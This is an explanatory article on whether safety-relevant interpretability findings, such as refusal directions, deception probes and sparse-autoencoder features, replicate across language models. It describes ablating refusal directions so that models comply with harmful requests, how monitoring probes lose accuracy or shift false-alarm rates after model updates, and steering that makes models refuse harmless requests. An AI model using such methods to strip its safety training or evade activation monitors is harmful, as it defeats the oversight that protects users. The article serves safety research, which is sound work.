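# Do Safety-Relevant Interpretability Findings Replicate Across Language Models Trained on Different Data?

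## What it means for an interpretability finding to replicate

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. In large language models, researchers look for internal quantities that track or control a behaviour. They have reported such quantities for refusing harmful requests, telling true statements from false ones, deception, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. A finding like this replicates if it also holds in another model, usually one that a different developer trained on different text.

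Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most analyses of circuits, the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour, examine a single model and often a single saved copy of it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list whether conclusions transfer between model families as an open question.

### Activations and directions

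A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compared models whose activations ranged from 2,048 to 4,096 numbers. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

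A direction is a vector in this space that researchers claim represents a concept or controls a behaviour. This claim rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its weak form holds that some concepts correspond to directions and in its strong form holds that all of them do. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong form is false for some models, while the success of the tools described below supports the weak form.

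The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. A researcher assembles a contrast set, two classes of texts that differ in the concept of interest and, ideally, in nothing else. For refusal the classes are harmful and harmless instructions; Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used 128 of each. The researcher runs the model on every text, records the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

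r = (1/n) Σ x⁺ − (1/m) Σ x⁻

Here x⁺ are the n activations on the first class and x⁻ are the m activations on the second. In a toy model where each activation is only two numbers, suppose two harmful instructions give (7, 1) and (1, 9), which average (4, 5), and two harmless ones give (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average (1, 1). The difference of means is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the same direction at length 1, (0.6, 0.8). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the refusal direction, which is a difference-of-means vector.

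### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then sums the results and a constant to get a score, w·x + b. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match human or machine labels. To use the probe as an alarm, someone must also choose the score above which it fires. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes this set-up for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

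In the toy model, the direction (0.6, 0.8) can serve as the weights. The harmful instructions then score 5.0 and 7.8 and the harmless ones score 1.2 and 1.6, so any threshold between 1.6 and 5.0 separates them.

Researchers usually grade a probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If the positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the negatives score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

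AUROC is calculated without setting a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the positive cases. At 2%, it caught 56.8%.

### Steering, ablation and sparse autoencoders

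A probe can succeed because a concept is present in the activations even if the model never uses it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, rates standard probing as a low-confidence method for this reason: it finds a correlation and checks no cause. Two interventions go further. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, and ablation removes it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formulas, for a direction r of length 1:

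steering: x′ = x + αr

ablation: x′ = x − (x·r)r

In the toy model, steering the harmless activation (2, 0) with strength α = 5 moves it to (5, 4) and raises its score from 1.2 to 6.2, into the harmful range. Ablating the direction from (7, 1) leaves (4, −3), whose score is zero. If a real model starts to refuse harmless requests under steering, the direction is enough to produce refusal. If refusal disappears under ablation, refusal depends on the direction, provided the model otherwise works as before. This condition failed for Google's Gemma-2-27B. When Armstrong and colleagues ablated its refusal direction, every response became repetitive, and they left the model out of their ablation results.

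Each of these tools requires the researcher to choose a concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small two-layer network that learns to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. The researcher then infers what a feature might stand for from the texts that activate it.

SAEs complicate replication because their results depend on the SAE's random starting weights as well as on the language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same data and changed only the seed, which determines those starting weights. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in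 *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that do reappear carry most of the signal relevant to the model's predictions. Still, when a feature seems absent from a second model, the model may have it and the SAE trained on that model may have missed it.

### What can differ between two models

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. For assistants, the definition needs to include more than these three things.

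Developers first build a corpus by filtering text, removing duplicates and mixing sources in chosen proportions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) calls the corpus together with these choices a data recipe. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, may split the same sentence into eight tokens in one model and eleven in another, so "the fifth token" no longer refers to the same word in both.

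A model's architecture and size determine its number of layers and the length of its activations. The 11 models in the study by Armstrong and colleagues have between 16 and 80 layers, so layer 60 of the largest has no counterpart in the smallest. Researchers often compare layers at the same relative depth instead, but this can mislead too. The team tested steering on ten models, and a refusal direction taken halfway through the layers worked in nine. In the tenth, Qwen2.5-72B, that direction produced no refusal at any strength, while one taken three quarters of the way through produced refusal every time, so a replication attempt that looked only at the midpoint would have recorded a failure.

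After pretraining, post-training turns the base model into an assistant and usually includes safety training. The chat template then wraps each user message in fixed markers, so the last token of a prompt, where many studies read the activation, may belong to the template rather than the user's message. The random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, and two pretraining runs can differ only in their seed.

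These choices affect what interpretability tools recover, even when models behave similarly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports on 61 models deliberately trained to have one of three kinds of quirk, using two base architectures and seven training methods. The researchers matched the models for how strongly they showed the quirk, but how easy it was to find from the models' internals still varied widely with the training objective, the data and the architecture. A training method that made one quirk easy to find often did not do so for another.

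### Three claims behind the word "replicates"

The weakest claim is that the same method works on a new model. A researcher builds a contrast set, extracts a direction from the new model, and checks that it separates the classes or changes the new model's behaviour. The researcher does not compare this direction with the one from the original model.

A claim of transfer is about the original direction itself. A researcher cannot copy that direction directly into the new model, whose activations may be longer. Even at equal length, as Bakker and Louizos note, the two models may use different coordinates. The researcher therefore fits a map from one model's activations to the other's (in some studies, a map that may only rotate the space), applies it to the direction and tests the result. Armstrong and colleagues measure recovery, which is the effect of the transferred direction divided by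 the effect of the new model's own direction, with both effects measured from the level without intervention. If the new model's own direction raises refusal of harmless prompts from 0% to 80% and the transferred one raises it to 40%, recovery is 50%. They add that a refusal direction is easy to rebuild in the new model from the same prompts. Transferring it successfully therefore saves little work and is mainly useful as evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

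Prompt-level agreement means that two models give similar scores, or behave similarly, on the same individual prompts. Chang and colleagues measure behavioural agreement by correlating how often two models fail to refuse each prompt in a large shared set.

A method can work in two models even if their results disagree on individual prompts. Suppose researchers extract a harmfulness direction separately in model A and model B and score the same eight prompts with each.

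| Prompt | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Harmful 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Harmful 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Harmful 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Harmless 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Harmless 4 | 1 | 4 |

In both models every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1 in each and the method has worked again. But the two models rank the four harmful prompts in exactly opposite order, a correlation of −1. An alarm threshold of 6.5 misses only the fourth harmful prompt in model A and only the first in model B. The correlation over all eight prompts is still 0.67, because of the gap between the harmful and harmless scores. A study of prompt-level agreement has to compute the correlation within a class.

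### Trott's five axes

Directions are only one kind of finding, and Trott asks more broadly what it means for two models to have the "same" mechanism. Trott proposes five axes along which a claim might carry over from one model to another. The sample claims are about attention heads, which move information between token positions.

- Functional: heads that do a given job exist in all the models.
- Positional: those heads sit at a similar place, for instance halfway up the stack.
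- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training, for instance after two billion tokens.
- Relational: they stand in the same relation to other parts, for instance in the layer directly after heads that do some other job.
- Configurational: they occupy the same region of the space of weights.

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. Repeating the method tests the functional axis. Transfer comes closest to testing the configurational axis, which Trott extends to geometric arrangements of activations. Prompt-level agreement has no axis of its own. It is a stricter test of function, because two components can fit the same definition on average but behave differently on individual texts.

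One case study shows why it helps to consider the axes of replication separately. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in the Pythia models, an open suite built for research, using four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters with nine seeds each. The heads emerged at about the same time across sizes and seeds, around 1,000 training steps, and a curve based on the training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in their strength. Their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to predictions, so the study does not show whether their function replicates.

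Replication across models is hard to study because developers seldom release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints of a model. Trott acknowledges this and adds that the available models reflect commercial and research interests, so they are not a representative sample of possible models. The question can still be important, and researchers can study it with the open model families Pythia and OLMo 2. Studies of position don't need checkpoints at all. These options are reasonable for basic mechanisms but only partly sufficient for safety findings, because the Pythia models have had no safety training and so have no trained refusal to examine. Researchers have to add the post-training themselves, as Chang and colleagues did with models from a different open suite.

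### Why safety work needs an answer

Google already uses probes as safeguards in publicly available versions of Gemini, and work by Kramár and colleagues informed those probes. A developer validates such a probe on one model, but that model later changes.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze them, and applied them to altered versions of the same models. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the technique. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the method still worked in cases where the original probe directions no longer did.

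AUROC can also stay nearly constant while a probe's false-alarm rate changes sharply. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and kept them fixed across 16 updates between publicly released models. In 11 of 18 comparisons the rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

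Other studies deliberately work across models. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* uses activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processes transcripts of Gemini's actions. The probe can show that the transcripts contain signs of deception, but not what Gemini represented internally when it acted. Bakker and Louizos transfer probes between independently trained models by representing each activation by its distances to a shared set of example texts. On average, the transferred probes keep at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC, so a probe that scored 0.90 in its original setting would still score about 0.84. Some fail, however, even where a probe built on the new model detects the same property well, and a developer without labelled data for that model would have no direct way to tell whether a transferred probe had failed.

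## General evidence that models learn similar representations

Two models can represent a concept in the same way even if the cosine between their directions for it is zero. The cosine is 1 when two directions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in the objective ties a concept to particular positions in the list of numbers that encodes it. Each training run therefore produces its own coordinate system, as two surveyors might map the same town using grids with different orientations.

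### Coordinate systems and rotation maps

The toy model above had a difference of means of (3, 4). Suppose a second model is identical except that its activation space is rotated by a quarter turn, so every (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Its activations on the harmful instructions are now (−1, 7) and (−9, 1), those on the harmless ones are (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and its difference of means is (−4, 3). The cosine between the two models' directions is zero. On the second model's activations, the first model's probe scores the harmful instructions 5.0 and −4.6 and the harmless ones 1.6 and −1.2, for an AUROC of 0.5. The second model's own direction still separates the classes perfectly.

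In a real model, chance would also produce a cosine near zero. For two random directions of length 1 in d dimensions, we can choose the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 2048 this is 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.044 and 0.044. If the refusal directions of two such models have a cosine of 0.01, the models' coordinates do not line up, but the models may still share the concept. A cosine of 0.3, more than 13 standard deviations from zero, would need an explanation other than chance.

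*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) partly explains why the coordinates should differ by a rotation rather than a more complicated distortion. Language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. Rotating the whole space does not affect this rescaling, so with the weights adjusted to match, the model would compute the same function. Stretching the space along one axis would change the lengths and break the equivalence. A model's function therefore fixes the angles between its directions but not the axes. As Murphy and Brostow point out, this argument applies to one model at a time. It does not guarantee that two separately trained models differ by a rotation, which has to be tested.

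To fit a rotation map, they run both models on the same texts and store the activations in two matrices, A and B, whose rows correspond. They subtract the average row from each matrix and look for the orthogonal matrix that brings A closest to B:

R = argmin ‖AO − B‖, over all orthogonal matrices O

The solution has the closed form R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB. Because R preserves all lengths and angles, it cannot create a resemblance by stretching some dimensions and shrinking others, as an unrestricted linear map can. R is still flexible, with about 2.1 million free parameters at d = 2048, so a fair test uses texts that were not used to fit it.

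McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted such maps between nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small open model with activations of 512 numbers. The versions share an architecture and training corpus but differ in their seeds. McCann trained an SAE on one seed and measured its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstructions capture. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average activation. On the other seeds' activations, the SAE's average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative from the output of the third layer (of six) onward. After a rotation fitted on a single batch of text, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. Coordinates also drift within a single training run. An SAE trained on an early checkpoint of one seed had an explained variance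 of −0.86 on the final checkpoint, which rose to 0.73 after rotation.

The recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it may seem. In an even smaller model that McCann also studied, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that only lined up the main axes of variation could therefore account for much of the gain. A stricter test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in two seeds. The average correlation was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, and even at the best layer only about half of the features exceeded 0.5. McCann also found that, at middle layers, 99% of features had a counterpart in another seed's SAE with a cosine above 0.5 before any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the coordinate systems differ by a random rotation, because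 a cosine of 0.5 between random directions in 512 dimensions would be 11 standard deviations from zero.

All nine Pythia seeds learned from the same text, but Murphy and Brostow tested rotations between models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), trained by different organisations on different data. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models, they fitted a rotation from one model to the other on 6,000 words, then steered the receiving model with the rotated directions of 300 other words. In late layers, the resulting shifts in the probabilities of about 2,500 further words correlated at 0.72 with the shifts caused by the receiving model's own directions. This was 92% of the 0.78 reached by the best unrestricted linear map, while rotations fitted on shuffled words failed.

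Part of this agreement comes from the vocabulary rather than the layers in between. Murphy and Brostow measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' tables of pairwise similarities between items. CKA is 1 when the tables match up to scale, and their version averages 0 for unrelated models. Word directions from different model families scored 0.78 in late layers. When they replaced the trained layers with random ones and kept only each model's trained output vocabulary, the score was still 0.57.

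### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives and on different types of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and texts as the shadows cast by real objects. The main evidence was that, as vision models and language models grow, the distances between items in their representations become more similar. If the hypothesis held in full, the choice of training corpus would matter less with each generation of models.

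*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations cannot converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation. It also notes that the mathematical argument for the Platonic explanation assumes that every type of data records the underlying events one to one, with nothing lost. Captions do not meet this condition, because they leave out most of what a photograph shows.

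A second criticism is about measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two features of large models raise similarity scores even when the models have nothing in common.

A model's width and depth can both raise its similarity scores by chance. With n items and activations of width d, the CKA of two unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to d/n, because high-dimensional data make accidental correlations more likely. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 items and activations with up to eight times as many numbers. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and the best chance score rises with the number of comparisons. Larger models are both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise with size even if their representations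 were no more similar.

### How to build a permutation null

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with the scores the same two models would get if their items did not correspond. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run both models on the same n items and compute the similarity score exactly as the study will report it, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the order of the items in the second model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Item 1 in the first model might now face item 407 in the second. Widths, depths and the overall spread of the activations stay the same, and only the correspondence between items is gone.
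3. Recompute the full score, again with the search over layers, and repeat with new shuffles, typically a few hundred times. These scores form the null distribution.
4. Put the real score in with the shuffled ones, sort them, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles).
5. Rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1: calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

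Suppose two small models have a similarity score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40, while two large models have a score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.60. The large models look more alike by raw score, but the calibrated score is 0.25 for both the small pair, (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), and the large pair, (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60).

Calibration also weakened part of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues recomputed similarity for 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it, and the other measures of global geometry also lost their trend.

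The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 under a local measure, which finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculates what fraction of them the two lists share. Unrelated models share about 1% (10 out of 1,023) whatever their width, so there was little inflation to remove. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They describe it as a refinement, not a refutation.

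*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replied that this comparison changes two things at once: the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper added a global measure that ignores distances. This measure finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, and counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, all 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with capability.

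You and colleagues then weighted each shared link by how closely its length agreed in the two models. Under the loosest setting, lengths that differ by 10% count as 0.91 of a match, and the local and global scores kept 86% and 83% of their original values. Under the next setting, the same difference counts as 0.39 of a match, and the scores kept 39% and 35%. They acknowledge that a stricter rule has to lower the scores, but the scores also rose less steeply with capability. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

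The global part of this conclusion is less certain than the local part. The spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The two measures therefore overlap, which may help explain why their scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

The result about distances matters for rotation maps because a rotation preserves every distance, so no rotation can exactly match two models whose distances differ. However, these studies compare language models with vision models, and two language models have far more in common. Murphy and Brostow found a CKA of 0.76 between the late-layer activations of language models from different families. They used a version of CKA that corrects for small samples, so the models' width doesn't explain the score. They also compared layers at one fixed relative depth,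 so a search over layers doesn't explain it either.

### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

SAEs let researchers compare models feature by feature. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one model with the feature in another that fired most similarly on the same tokens. They dropped pairs that responded to punctuation or padding, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. They then compared the geometry of the remaining 10% to 30% of pairs across the two models.

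Lan and colleagues compared features from middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On a measure that allows linear transformations, similarity was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. On a measure that compares the distances between features, it was 0.195, against 0.0004. Here too, agreement is clear but much weaker when the measure takes distances into account. The scores cover only the minority of features that were matched, and the matching method requires a common tokenizer, so they compared closely related models.

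In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) removed the tokenizer restriction by cutting text at points where all the models' tokens end together. They trained one feature dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each feature is meant to represent the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate SAEs achieved.

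This shows that one set of features can describe, with little loss of accuracy, four models trained on different data. The models might not learn the same features independently, because the shared dictionary's training objective rewards features from one model that also reconstruct the activations of the others. Activation correlations were 1.8 times as high in the shared dictionary as when Ognev and colleagues trained separate SAEs and matched the features afterwards.

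Even SAEs trained on the same model learn different sets of features when their random seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose found this in three language models and with several SAE designs. The sets differed more for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, than for an older design that penalises total activation. They conclude that an SAE gives one useful breakdown of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

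Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns. Descriptions of them written by a language model mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Around 8% of features were still unstable after longer training, on 10 billion tokens.

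However, the unstable features together occupied much the same subspace of the activations from seed to seed, so they were not random. Two SAEs can divide one subspace into different features, just as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. Most of these features pointed in unrestricted directions, and SAEs recovered them almost every time. The other 20 all lay in a single plane, and each reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As a control, the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable there, although an automated test of the feature descriptions could still give high scores.

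The amount of training data also affects whether SAEs learn the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million, 29% matched. As in McCann's rotation experiment, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the individual features are the same.

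When a second model's SAE has no refusal or deception feature, the SAE may have divided the relevant subspace differently, or been trained on too little data, or on text where the concept rarely appears. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by comparing subspaces instead of single features, or by computing a difference of means, which doesn't require an SAE.

### From general similarity to one safety concept

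A safety finding usually concerns one direction among thousands, and an overall similarity score barely depends on any one direction. If the variation in an activation of 2,048 numbers were spread evenly, each direction would hold about 0.05% of it, and a map could lose 20 directions completely and still have an explained variance of 0.99. Variation in real activations is much less even, so a safety-relevant direction may hold more or less than 0.05%, and one cannot tell which from the overall score.

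Similarity can also be lower than average for individual concepts. Lan and colleagues compared groups of features on particular topics in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. Features for emotions had a similarity of 0.60, against 0.12 for shuffled pairs. Features for countries had a similarity of 0.39, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs. The difference for countries was not statistically significant, but with only 21 features the test had little power.

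These studies are also limited by their materials. They used captioned pictures, common single words and general web text, and did not specifically select harmful requests or deliberate lies. Ognev and colleagues built their shared dictionary on base models, and Murphy and Brostow also ran their main tests on base models. Refusal in assistants depends heavily on post-training, which each developer designs separately, so two models could represent almost everything they learned from the web similarly and still differ in what leads them to refuse.

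A similarity score computed on safety prompts can still mislead if it is compared with the wrong null distribution. Suppose two models both separate harmful from harmless prompts but rank the harmful ones in opposite orders, as in the eight-prompt table above. Shuffling all the prompts together destroys the separation, so with a few dozen prompts in each class the real score would easily exceed the shuffled scores, and the models would appear similar. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need shuffles that preserve the groups. Shuffling harmful prompts only among themselves, and harmless prompts likewise, keeps the separation in every shuffled copy. The real score can then exceed the shuffled scores only if the two models also treat individual prompts within a class similarly.

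## Refusal directions in released models

Researchers have repeated the search for a refusal direction in many released models. They mostly agree that such directions exist but disagree about what the directions show.

### The original thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of thirteen open chat models from five families and four developers.

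| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Fine-tuning |
| Yi Chat | 01.AI | 6, 34 | Fine-tuning |
| Gemma IT | Google | 2, 7 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-2 Chat | Meta | 7, 13, 70 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-3 Instruct | Meta | 8, 70 | Preference optimisation |

For each model, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. The difference between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations at each layer and token is one candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates.

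To choose among the candidates, they tested each one on a further 32 instructions of each kind. Generating full replies would have been slow, so they used the fact that each model tends to open its refusals with the same token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If p is the probability that a reply starts with a refusal token, the score is its log-odds:

refusal score = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 2.2, 0.5 gives 0, and 0.01 gives −4.6. The team chose the candidate direction whose ablation lowered the score most on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to make the score positive on harmless instructions, ablating it had to leave the output on harmless instructions almost unchanged, and the candidate could not come from the last fifth of the layers. The last condition excludes directions that only stop the model from writing "I".

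The team then tested the chosen direction on 100 new harmful instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction reduced refusal, and a separate classifier rated many of the replies as unsafe. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

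Ablation had few side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models.

The size of the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On another set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 70B with the direction removed complied with 4.4% under its default system prompt and 62.9% without one. Qwen 72B complied with 78.0% and 79.2%, respectively. Arditi and colleagues suggest that removing the direction disables trained refusal but not the ability to follow instructions, and Llama-2's default prompt instructs it to avoid harmful content.

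The method searches for a direction that works, so success shows that at least one exists, but not whether there are others. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as "more of an existence proof" than a study of the best way to extract the direction.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many other refusal directions. They started from a random direction, rather than averaging activations, and adjusted it step by step until adding it produced refusals and ablating it removed them while leaving replies to harmless prompts unchanged.

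They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ negative and at least one positive,

where the b's are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane, including its edges, and it contains the toy model's direction (0.6, 0.8). In a refusal cone, every direction should control refusal.

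Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. However, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added, and in the Qwen 2.5 family this happened sooner in smaller models. The team suggests that longer activations leave room for more refusal directions. Activations have 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

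A model can have several refusal directions without having several refusal mechanisms. Even when two directions are at right angles, ablating one changes the input to later layers, which can weaken the other. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this, so they also searched for directions that can be ablated without changing each other's strength at any layer. They found several that affected refusal more than random directions did, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. They conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms, but acknowledge as a limitation that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies.

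If many different directions work within one model, two models' directions could differ because the teams extracted different members of similar cones. A difference of means can also capture content other than refusal. The optimised directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less on average than difference-of-means directions did, so some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues measured probably came from this other content.

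### Harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts

In the original contrast set, the model refuses the harmful instructions and answers the harmless ones, so the difference of means cannot separate a representation of harm from a representation of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated them using harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

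They compared activations at two positions in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, so a harmful instruction that the model accepted had activations similar to those of other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, including the template, activations grouped by whether the model refused, so the same instruction had activations similar to those of other accepted instructions. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

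Steering along either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues distinguished the two by appending a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the models normally answer "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually did not. For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote negative replies whatever the question, while the harmfulness direction seems to change how the model assesses the request.

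Anyone repeating this work should check which token ends each instruction. Chang and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the same position in models they had trained themselves. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the instruction's final token explained the scores along that direction, so they did not compare the refusal direction with it. The question about harm is evidence against such a simple explanation for the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, but a replication that only extracts the direction could miss the problem.

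### Refusals for different reasons

Models also refuse requests that are harmless but impossible, incomplete or outside their knowledge. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues extracted separate directions for eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice and questions that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular.

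Steering along the directions nevertheless had similar effects. The team built a test set on which each unsteered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, steering along any of ten directions raised both refusal rates to at least 85%. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised both rates above 90% in Gemma, to 65% and 70% in Llama, and not at all in Qwen.

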